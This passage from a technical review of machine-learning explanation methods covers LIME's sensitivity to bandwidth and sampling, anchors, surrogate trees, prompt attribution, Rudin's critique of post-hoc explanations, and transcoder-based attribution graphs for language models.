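The choice of bandwidth can also distort the coefficients. In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a simplified LIME that weights perturbations by their actual distance from the input. They applied it to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, plus eight features that the function ignores. At a bandwidth of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally to the function. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished. With LIME's default weights, the bandwidth has no effect on the coefficients for linear models, but it does for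 non-linear ones. In the later analysis, one coefficient for a model trained on wine data changed sign as the bandwidth varied, so the same feature could appear to raise or lower the prediction.

The formal guarantee behind these formulas is weak. For ten features and four bins, it requires more than 10¹⁶ perturbations, while the standard software uses 5,000. The experiments are more informative because 5,000 perturbations were enough to match the predicted values. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a similar theory for words, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives one for image patches. According to the 2021 paper, when the bandwidth is large, a patch gets a large positive coefficient if the network's score is significantly higher with the patch visible.

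### Where the neighbourhood should lie

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) question whether the surrogate should be centred on the input at all. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, they argue that to explain a decision, the surrogate must match the model well at the nearest decision boundary, where the model switches from one decision to the other. Perturbations around the input may all get the same decision, and then they contain no information about the boundary.

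Their method generates inputs farther and farther from the original until it finds one for which the model makes a different decision. It then samples evenly within a ball around that input, so that the samples fall on both sides of the decision boundary, and fits a linear surrogate to the model's decisions on them.

To compare this with LIME, they measured local fidelity in a ball around each original input, with a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest input in the dataset. They scored fidelity by AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

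| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing LIME's weights helped little, even though the researchers tuned the width for performance on each dataset. They suggest that features that influence predictions across the whole dataset hide those that matter only locally. All the models in this test were random forests (large ensembles of decision trees) with numerical inputs, so the figures may differ for neural networks. Boundary sampling also shows only what separates approval from refusal nearby, whereas LIME's coefficients describe the score, which can vary a lot without changing the decision.

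### Different runs, different explanations

Because LIME draws its perturbations at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. For the loan scorer at w = 1, the typical error of each coefficient is about 0.25/√n for n perturbations. With 20 perturbations the error is 0.056, so C will usually get a small nonzero coefficient whose sign varies from run to run, even though the scorer doesn't use C. With 1,000 perturbations, the error falls to 0.008.

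Real models have more features, many with similar coefficients. *S-LIME* (2021) describes repeated runs of LIME on one medical example, with 1,000 perturbations per run. The order of the top two features changed between runs, and so did the choice of the fourth and fifth. The S-LIME method, a variant of LIME that adapts its perturbations to stabilise the result, selected the same top four features in all 20 repetitions.

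A common measure for such comparisons is the Jaccard index, the number of features that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Other studies use the cosine similarity between the two lists of coefficients, which can be high even when the most important feature differs between runs. For example, if one run gives two features coefficients of 0.50 and 0.49 and another gives them 0.49 and 0.50, the cosine similarity is above 0.999. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two indices, one for whether repeated runs select the same features and one for whether a feature's coefficient stays the same.

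More perturbations reduce the random variation but not the effect of the user's choices. One such choice is the reference, the values that replace whatever LIME removes. In *GLIME* (2023), explanations computed with different references had a Jaccard index below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 perturbations. Sokol and Flach give an example with a photo that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. They hid all but one patch of the photo. The probability was still 77% when they filled each hidden patch with its own average colour, but the network's top prediction changed to "Siberian husky" when they filled the hidden patches with black. The average colours can leave outlines of the dog visible, so the network may still have recognised it by its shape.

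Some methods search for a better setting automatically. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable explanation that still fits the model well enough locally, as measured by R². But a stable explanation can still fit the model poorly. DLIME, a variant that replaces random perturbations with clusters of training examples, gives the same explanation each time it is run on the same prediction. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) tested DLIME on eight datasets and reported a perfect stability score of 1.000 on all of them, with R² ranging from 0.26 to 0.76.

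### Anchors: rules that state where they apply

A list of coefficients gives no indication of how far from the original input it remains valid. LIME's inventors addressed this in 2018 with anchors, which are if-then rules that also come from perturbed inputs. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to secure the model's decision, almost regardless of the other features. It comes with two figures:

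- Precision is the share of perturbed inputs meeting the conditions that get the same decision as the original.
- Coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions.

The user sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, and the search adds conditions until a rule reaches it, favoring rules with high coverage. For the approved applicant, the rule "steady income" has a coverage and a precision of 50%. Adding "low debt" raises the precision to 100% and lowers the coverage to 25%. For someone without a steady income, the rule "no steady income" is enough to predict refusal, with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%.

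This describes the loan scorer's decision more directly than a list of coefficients, because according to the rule, the two conditions together are enough for approval. But it doesn't show whether an applicant could get approval without them. It also omits the size of the score, so it would be the same if the applicant had scored 0.51. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also note that anchors may not explain complex outputs well.

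A rule's precision depends on how the method generates perturbations. The rule "low debt and long at the address" has a precision of 50% if each feature varies independently, because only half of the applicants who meet it then have a steady income. All real applicants who meet it have a steady income, so its precision among them is 100%, and the rule would be a valid anchor containing a feature that the scorer ignores.

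### One tree for several classes

LIME fits a separate formula for each class, which makes the formulas hard to compare. For example, the same patch might count towards both "tennis ball" and "golden retriever", but the two formulas would not show how the probabilities change together. Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree fits one regression tree to several classes at once. Each node tests whether a patch is visible, and each leaf contains an estimated probability for every class in the comparison. A user can follow different branches to see how hiding a particular patch would change the probabilities, or which patches would have to change for another class to become the most probable.

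A tree can also represent patches that matter in combination. In the Eskimo dog example, LIME gave the two most important patches coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the network's probability was 77%. Showing the second raised it by four percentage points to 81%, whereas the linear formula implies a rise of about 30 points.

A tree large enough to make no errors has the further advantage that the choice of weights doesn't affect the explanation. For the loan scorer, a tree that tests A and then B reproduces every score exactly, so its best fit is the same for any positive w. The weights in LIME affect the explanation because a linear formula cannot match the scorer everywhere.

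Sokol and Flach guarantee perfect fidelity for a surrogate tree under certain conditions, which image patches can satisfy. But the tree may need to be large. Eleven patches can be visible or hidden in 2,048 combinations, and in the worst case an exact tree needs a leaf for each. The guarantee also covers only images with hidden patches, so it depends on the colour used to replace them.

### Neural decision trees inside LIME

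Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced LIME's linear formula with a neural decision tree. Their method first grows an ordinary tree on the weighted perturbations. It then converts this tree into a small neural network in which every yes/no test becomes a gradual transition. Finally, it adjusts all the tests and leaf values together by gradient descent.

The surrogate was used to explain networks with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. Fidelity is the R² between the outputs of the surrogate and the network on perturbations around each input, and stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs.

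| Dataset | R², linear | R², ordinary tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
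| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The column for the linear surrogate may be the most important. On six of the eight datasets, the linear surrogate explains at most slightly more than half of the variation in the network's scores, even close to the input, so its coefficients describe a poor approximation of the network. In a separate experiment that varied network depth, linear surrogates often had an R² below 0.2 for networks with three or more hidden layers.

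The neural tree has the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets, and the linear surrogate does better on the eighth, Ames house prices. GLIME, which also uses a linear surrogate but draws its perturbations closer to the input, scores higher still on Ames (0.913) and beats the neural tree on breast cancer (0.825 against 0.785). The region LIME samples from can therefore matter as much as the type of surrogate.

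One reason to treat the neural tree's figures with caution is that the definition of fidelity does not require fresh perturbations, and a flexible surrogate has an advantage if it is scored on the perturbations used to fit it. Readability is another. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a user can still follow a path from root to leaf. But with gradual tests, several leaves contribute to every output, as in Frosst and Hinton's soft trees, so a single path is only part of the calculation.

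### Surrogates for a language model's prompt

The same approach can show which parts of a prompt led a language model to its answer. The components are sentences or passages, each perturbation deletes some of them, and the score is the probability that the model then gives to its original answer. ContextCite uses this approach to trace answers to their sources, fitting a sparse linear formula to the scores.

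Prompts often repeat information, which creates a problem for linear surrogates. Suppose either of two passages is enough for the model to give its answer, so the score is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. With the same weights as in the loan example, each passage gets a coefficient of 1 − p. This coefficient is 0.5 at w = 1 but approaches 0 as w approaches 0, because deleting one passage alone doesn't change the score. A very local surrogate would therefore make both passages look unimportant, even though deleting both would remove the answer.

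A surrogate that includes combinations of passages avoids this error. ProxySPEX, for example, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on partly masked prompts and extracts the important combinations from the trees. Such methods need enough queries to distinguish the combinations. Even 20 passages form 190 pairs, and each query requires running the language model again.

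## What close agreement between surrogate and network shows

High fidelity means that the surrogate's outputs are similar to the network's. People often also take it as evidence that the surrogate is just as accurate as the network or relies on the same features, but each of those claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Same outputs | Compare the two models' outputs on a stated set of inputs |
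| Same accuracy on the task | Compare both models with the correct answers |
| Same features used | Change one feature at a time and see whether both outputs respond alike |
| Same internal steps | Compare the intermediate values inside both models, and alter them |

Two models with identical outputs on a set of inputs are equally accurate on that set, but equally accurate models can give different outputs. For example, two loan models that each misclassify 10% of applicants agree on only 80% of decisions if their errors don't overlap. Two models can also compute the same outputs from the same features in different steps. The three-leaf tree for the loan scorer uses A and B and returns the same scores as the two-unit network, but it never computes A + B − 1. A tree or formula usually has no intermediate values that correspond to a network's layers, which is one reason researchers also build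 surrogates of single layers.

### A surrogate that reads the wrong feature

The rule "low debt and long at the address", which would pass as an anchor for real applicants, can also serve as a global surrogate for the loan scorer: approve if B and C are both true. It makes the same decision as the scorer for every real applicant, because C always equals A among them. The formula

g = 0.1 + 0.3C + 0.5BC

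even reproduces every score, with an R² of 1. But the scorer never reads C, so the explanation is wrong about which features matter.

Testing on more real applicants would not reveal the mistake, because the two formulas give different scores only when A and C differ. For an applicant with a steady income, low debt and a new address, the scorer gives 0.9 and the surrogate gives 0.1. If all eight combinations of A, B and C are equally common, the two models agree on 75% of decisions, and the surrogate's R² falls from 1 to about −0.71.

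Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe the same problem in medicine. A network that diagnoses disease from X-rays might use the patient's position instead of signs of the disease. If position and disease go together in every population available for testing, this network makes the same predictions as one that uses signs of the disease. Adding another hospital helps only if position and disease don't go together there. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks, but someone has to create that case deliberately, for instance by editing an image or by imaging every patient in one fixed position.

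Such tests are possible in practice. Oh and Jin discuss networks that appeared to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays but relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. When researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

With a trained network, however, the result of such a test can be hard to interpret. Suppose a network learned the loan scores from real applicants and computes

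f = 0.1 + 0.3M + 0.5MB, where M = aA + (1 − a)C.

Every value of a gives the correct score for all four kinds of applicant, so the training data do not determine a. Its value in the trained network depends on the random starting weights and other details of training. For the applicant with a steady income, low debt and a new address, the score is 0.1 + 0.8a, which is 0.9 if a is 1, 0.5 if a is 0.5, and 1.7 if a is 2.

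Changing C alone therefore shows how much this particular network relies on C. But another network trained on the same data could rely on C more or less, and the difference would never show in the scores of real applicants. A real network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs may not follow such a simple formula.

Even if a surrogate matched a network on every possible input, including off-distribution ones, this would not show that the two work by the same mechanism. Oh and Jin make the same argument about a model and the natural process it predicts, since the model can match every outcome through a different internal structure.

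### High fidelity with lower accuracy

Eshbaugh's insurance experiment shows how far fidelity and accuracy can diverge. Eshbaugh measured the linear surrogate's fidelity, which was 0.92, and also how well three models predicted the actual insurance costs.

| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

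The surrogate predicts costs less well than a linear model that someone could have fitted without the network. This is surprising, because under ideal conditions the two linear models would be identical. Let y be a person's cost and m(x) the average cost among people with features x. For any formula g,

E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − m)²] + E[(m − g)²].

The first term on the right doesn't depend on g, so the linear formula closest to the costs is also the one closest to m. If the network had learned m exactly and both linear fits were optimal on the same distribution of people, fitting to the network and fitting to the costs would give the same formula, with an R² of 0.78.

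The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 must therefore come from errors in the network or from estimation, which includes the effects of limited data, imperfect fitting and measurement on different samples. If both fits were optimal on one distribution, a linear formula could correct 0.11 of the network's total squared error of 0.13 (on the R² scale), raising its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training normally removes errors that are so easy to correct, so estimation probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Error ranges for the insurance figures would help to settle this, but Eshbaugh gives none.

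The broader conclusion doesn't depend on the gap. If the network had learned m exactly and the surrogate matched the ordinary linear model, the surrogate's fidelity would be 0.78/0.87, or about 0.90, even though it contained nothing that the network had learned beyond a linear formula. A surrogate with a fidelity of about 0.9 can therefore miss the network's entire advantage over a simpler model. Likewise, if the loan scorer's scores were the true probabilities of repayment, its linear surrogate would be the formula that an ordinary regression on repayment records would approach.

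Eshbaugh's experiment with Californian house prices shows that fidelity also can't be used to predict which model is more accurate. The surrogate imitated the network equally well in the middle income range and in the highest-income tenth. In the middle range, the network's typical error was 0.519 and the surrogate's was 0.199 higher. In the highest-income tenth, the network's error rose to 0.927 and the surrogate's was 0.086 lower than that.

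### Language models as surrogates for one another

Some surrogates were never trained to imitate the model they explain. Companies often keep the weights of their language models secret, so outside researchers study an open model and hope their findings also hold for a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families can stand in for one another. The main test used BoolQ, a set of true/false questions about short passages.

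For each of 3,270 questions, they recorded a model's log-odds,

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they calculated r², the squared correlation, first between the two sets of log-odds and then between the two sets of deletion effects. Unlike the R² used for fidelity above, r² ignores differences in scale. A model whose log-odds are always three times another's has an r² of 1 with it.

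The median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for deletion effects, so models that agreed fairly well on the answers agreed less well on which sentences supported them. The difference was larger for single words, where the median was about the same for predictions but only 0.168 for deletion effects. Random variation explains little of this, because repeated runs of the same models showed that noise alone would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair.

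However, the figure for predictions depends heavily on which questions the comparison includes.

| Questions included | Median r², predictions | Median r², deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right | 0.883 | 0.586 |
| Both right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

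When both models are right and all the questions have the same answer, the order reverses, and the models agree more on the effects of deletions than on their log-odds. Suppose, for example, that two models both have average log-odds of +5 on "true" questions and −5 on "false" ones, with equal numbers of each. Within each group, each model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 and are uncorrelated with the other model's. Their r² is then about 0.74 over all questions but zero within either group. The overall figure is high only because both models usually get the answer right. Deletion effects are less prone to this problem because each one compares two scores for the same question.

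The last two rows also need caution because selecting questions that both models answer correctly removes much of the variation in their log-odds, which tends to lower r². Chlenski and colleagues therefore present the reversal as a diagnostic alongside the overall results. The reversal shows that 0.718 overstates how closely the models' predictions match in detail, but it doesn't show that models agree more on reasons than on answers. Agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing a surrogate, since the pairs with the highest overall r² for predictions also tended to have the highest r² for deletion effects.

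The study also compared attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on other words, in five open models. Across pairs of these models, the median r² between average attention weights was 0.904, far higher than for deletion effects. Yet one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's deletion effects, or 19.9% when the researchers ignored whether a deletion raised or lowered the log-odds. Attention therefore gives some indication of how much a sentence matters, but almost none of which answer it supports.

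Another internal measure was the change in a model's final activations when a sentence is deleted. The models largely agreed on the size of this change, with a median r² of 0.843, but much of that agreement came from the sentences' different roles. For example, deleting an instruction changes every model's activations a great deal. For passage sentences alone, the median r² was 0.599. The models agreed much less on how far the change pointed towards one answer or the other, with a median r² of 0.201 for all sentences and 0.137 for passage sentences. Models can therefore have similar internal measurements but differ in what leads them to their answers.

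A surrogate can still be a good guide in some cases. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to explain the closed model GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly a single passage sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen picked out GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% by counting the words shared with the question. In the other two thirds, Qwen's rate was 47%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict where it would be a good guide.

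The surrogate also did little to explain errors it did not share. Across six target models, when the target was wrong and Qwen was right, the two had the same most influential sentence in only 40% to 49% of top-third cases. Someone investigating a closed model's mistake is therefore likely to need evidence from that model itself.

Predictions also had the higher median on three other sets of questions, but all of these tests were classification tasks with a few fixed answers. They did not cover open-ended writing, which is the more common use of language models. The study also left out models that give users no probabilities, including the Claude and GPT-5 families. Deleting a sentence can itself produce a prompt unlike the text a model was trained on, so some disagreement may reflect how models handle damaged text.

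### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The limits of fidelity are central to a well-known case against post-hoc explanations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong" and that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models instead. Her argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal that model.
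2. Nobody would then need the original model, because the explanation could replace it.
3. A readable explanation of a model that really is a black box must therefore be inaccurate for some inputs.
4. If users cannot know whether an explanation is correct, they cannot know whether to trust the explanation or the original model.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. It is wrong in one case in ten, which she considers too often for users to trust it.

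She thinks it matters more that a surrogate may match the original model almost perfectly and still use different features. Models that predict whether someone will be arrested again usually rely on age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data she has worked with. A surrogate might therefore predict the model's outputs well with a rule based on race, even if race is not one of the model's inputs. This is the same error as replacing A with C in the loan scorer.

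Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model may not account for age and criminal history properly, and some of their effect may appear as an effect of race. She thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. Whether the scores disadvantage Black defendants is a separate question, since a score can do that without using race as an input.

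### Objections and replies

The first two steps of the argument treat a completely faithful explanation as a copy of the original model. That is reasonable if "faithful" means following the same internal steps, but not if it means giving the same outputs. The exact tree for a ReLU network gives the same outputs in a different form. That tree is usually too large to read, but a small exact surrogate would be a useful discovery. Monke and colleagues used such surrogates to find that some of their networks computed a single linear formula on the data. Rudin could accept this example, because she would then recommend replacing the network with the formula.

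One objection to the third step is that an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. An anchor, for example, can be exactly right within its stated scope without replacing the model. Rudin would reply that an explanation may leave out so much that it makes no sense. She shows heat maps for a photo of a dog that look almost the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Each map may correctly mark the parts of the photo the network relies on, but neither shows why the network would give the photo one label rather than the other.

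The example of 90% agreement is also weaker than it seems, because a user can run both models on the case in question and discard the explanation if their outputs differ. But this check doesn't detect a surrogate that matches the network's output using different features. The rule based on C, for example, passes the check for every real applicant. So Rudin's point about different features is harder to answer than her point about imperfect agreement.

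Distrust of an explanation does not always justify distrust of the model, either. A model's record of correct predictions can be a reason to rely on it, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* recommends giving clinicians information about a system's reliability alongside its explanations. However, a model can predict well by relying on something irrelevant. Rudin mentions a network that picked up the word "portable" on X-ray images, which described the equipment and not the patient. She writes that even an explainable model, her term for a black box with a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed this. Imperfect explanations can therefore reveal some errors that accuracy figures do not show.

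Others reply that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they contain falsehoods. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and that scientists often distort their models on purpose. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. *Idealization and Explainable AI* similarly proposes that an explanation model can serve as an idealised representation of a black box. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that users must remain aware of where and how the explanation departs from the model.

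That condition is hard to meet for many surrogates. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes unreliable at high pressure, but someone with a linear surrogate and a single fidelity figure doesn't know where the surrogate fails. Separate fidelity figures for different groups of inputs would help, but they wouldn't show whether the surrogate uses the wrong features. A developer can also build a model so that its post-hoc explanations mislead, whereas comparisons with scientific idealisation assume that the people simplifying are honest about it.

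*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also argues that accepting a readable model is much like accepting a post-hoc explanation, because both are simplifications. The comparison is only partly right, because anyone can see exactly how a readable model reached its prediction, even if the model describes the world badly. A surrogate may misstate the network's calculation as well as the world.

A more practical defence is that explanations can give people a functional understanding of a model. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, an explanation doesn't need to reproduce a model's reasoning if it helps users predict how outputs will change when inputs change. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to describe how the experts reached their judgments.

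This defence works for the loan scorer's decisions on real applicants, since someone who believes the rule based on C can predict them all. It fails when an approved applicant asks whether moving house would affect their loan. The rule based on C predicts a refusal, but the scorer would still give them 0.9. The move creates a combination of features that didn't occur among earlier applicants. Predicting the effects of a change therefore often requires knowing which features the model uses, and fidelity on past cases cannot establish that.

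Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using a readable model from the start. Her main example is a set of three rules for predicting arrest within two years, based only on age, sex and the number of past offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She argues that readable models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box.

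This argument is strong when the data are loan forms or criminal records. COMPAS is an imperfect example of replacing a complex model, though. Rudin notes that experts designed it and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The argument is also harder to apply to language models. Nobody has built a readable model with comparable abilities, so the alternative to an imperfect explanation may be no explanation.

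Rudin's more modest proposal, to call many post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions", also suits these cases. The surrogate based on C would be correct as a summary, because the scorer approves exactly those real applicants who have low debt and have lived long at their address, even though their address has no effect on the decision.

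## Surrogates built from a network's own layers

A surrogate fitted only to a network's outputs can compute them differently from the network, which is how the formula based on C could copy every score of the loan scorer. Replacing each layer with a readable stand-in that must give the same result as that layer constrains the surrogate more, because its intermediate values, and not only its outputs, must match the network's.

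This could bring a surrogate much closer to mechanistic agreement, but only at the boundaries between layers. The hidden layer of the two-unit loan network has activations A and ReLU(A + B − 1). A stand-in trained to replace that layer could compute C and ReLU(C + B − 1) instead. It would give the right activations for every real applicant but be wrong about A, for the same reason as before. Working layer by layer makes it easier to locate such a mistake but doesn't help detect it.

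### How a transcoder replaces a layer

Researchers have developed this approach mainly for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's vector separately through a hidden layer of neurons. Both kinds of layer add their results to each token's vector. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

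Transcoders are meant to avoid the mixed meanings of single neurons. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce the output of one MLP layer from the same input. In the form given by Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, it computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ŷ = W₂z + b₂,

where h is the input to the MLP layer and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of the layer's true output y. Each number in z is the activation of one transcoder feature, which is a unit inside the transcoder and not an input like income. Training minimises the squared error between y and ŷ plus a penalty that pushes most activations to zero. There are usually far more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the next tokens it makes more likely.

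A replacement model replaces all the MLP layers with transcoders and keeps the original attention layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built replacement models for a small 18-layer language model and for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

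### Reconstruction and replacement

Reconstruction error measures how well a transcoder imitates its own layer. A common form is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = E[‖y − ŷ‖²] / E[‖y − ȳ‖²],

where ȳ is the layer's average output. This is 1 − R², applied to a vector. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

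Replacement is about the predictions of the whole model. Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which the original and the replacement model give the same most probable next token. The KL divergence compares all the probabilities,

KL = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)),

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the original and the replacement give to token t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

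Top-token agreement and KL divergence can give conflicting results. If the original gives "an" 52% and "a" 48%, and the replacement gives the reverse, their top tokens differ although the KL divergence is only 0.003. If the original gives "an" 99% and the replacement gives it 60%, with "a" taking the rest each time, the top tokens agree but the divergence is about 0.46.

Reconstruction error can also be a poor guide to how well a stand-in replaces a layer. Suppose a layer outputs two independent numbers, one with a variance of 1 that determines the prediction and one with a variance of 9 that has no effect on it. A stand-in that reproduces only the second number, and replaces the first with its average, has an FVU of 0.1 but loses all the information that determines the prediction. Reproducing only the first number instead raises the FVU to 0.9 but leaves every prediction unchanged.

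Small reconstruction errors can also build up. In a running replacement model, each transcoder receives vectors that already contain the errors of earlier ones, so its inputs differ from the original model's vectors, on which it was trained. Without error correction, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To exclude very predictable tokens, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which made the test demanding.

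### The local replacement model and its graph

A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to any particular prediction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record every MLP output. They also record the attention weights (together called attention patterns) and the denominators by which the model rescales its vectors.
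2. They keep the attention patterns and denominators fixed at the recorded values.
3. They replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's estimate plus an error term, e = y − ŷ, which makes up the difference.

Since ŷ + e = y, every layer passes on exactly what it did in the original, so the output for this prompt is also the same. The method also works on other transformers. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) makes the same substitutions in an image generator, again without changing the result on the chosen input.

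Fixing the attention patterns and denominators also makes the connections between features linear. Apart from constants, the total input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, each equal to the source's activation multiplied by a weight. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. The default settings in *Circuit Tracing* remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.

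Hanna and Ameisen used such graphs to study how the open model Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The model outputs "an", and in the graph, features for "accountant" feed into features that promote "an". This suggests that the model has already selected the noun when it outputs the article. To test this, they set the planned noun's features to zero in cases the model had gotten right, and it produced "an" correctly less often. In cases it had gotten wrong, multiplying the activations of these features by five made it produce "an" correctly much more often, while multiplying those of randomly selected features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a", the more common one, so the planned noun seems to matter mainly when the model has to output something other than its usual article.

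Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from features rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The replacement score is usually lower because a path can run into an error term at any step. If 20% of every node's input came from errors, a path of two steps would keep 64% of its influence and a path of four steps only 41%.

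On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Path length probably accounts for much of the difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

Shorter paths are easier to follow but may not be the ones the model uses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders give a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers, while cross-layer transcoders collapse all seven into features at the first layer. The ordinary transcoders' graph also has "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that strengthen one another, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph agrees less with the model's mechanism, despite its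 better replacement score.

### An exact match is not yet an explanation

A local replacement model reproduces the prediction exactly however bad its transcoder is, because the error term contains whatever the transcoder got wrong. The exact match therefore doesn't show that the model explains the prediction correctly. For the loan scorer, a surrogate that gives everyone 0.375 has an error term of 0.525 for the approved applicant. The total is 0.9, the same as the scorer's output, although the surrogate uses no information about the applicant. If low debt then changes to high debt, the scorer's output falls to 0.4, while the surrogate with its stored error term still gives 0.9.

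A small error term is better, but even that doesn't show that a surrogate uses the same mechanisms as the network. The formula based on C needs no error term for this applicant, yet it responds wrongly when A or C changes alone. Ameisen and colleagues say of their own surrogates that an exact match with the network "does not guarantee" that both use the same mechanisms.

The graph also does not show what caused an error, because an error term has arrows leading out of it but none leading in. A reader can see only how much the error contributed to a later feature, which Mazur and colleagues calculate as, in essence, the product of the error vector and the gradient of that feature's input. The graph does not explain why attention moved information from one token to another either, since the attention patterns are fixed. For example, when the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National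 Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

Perturbation tests whether a surrogate works by the same mechanism as the original network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being able to substitute a feature into a network from explaining the network causally, and requires an intervention for the stronger claims. Ameisen and colleagues removed individual features in the original model and measured the effect on later ones. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph, so the graphs are a useful source of hypotheses.

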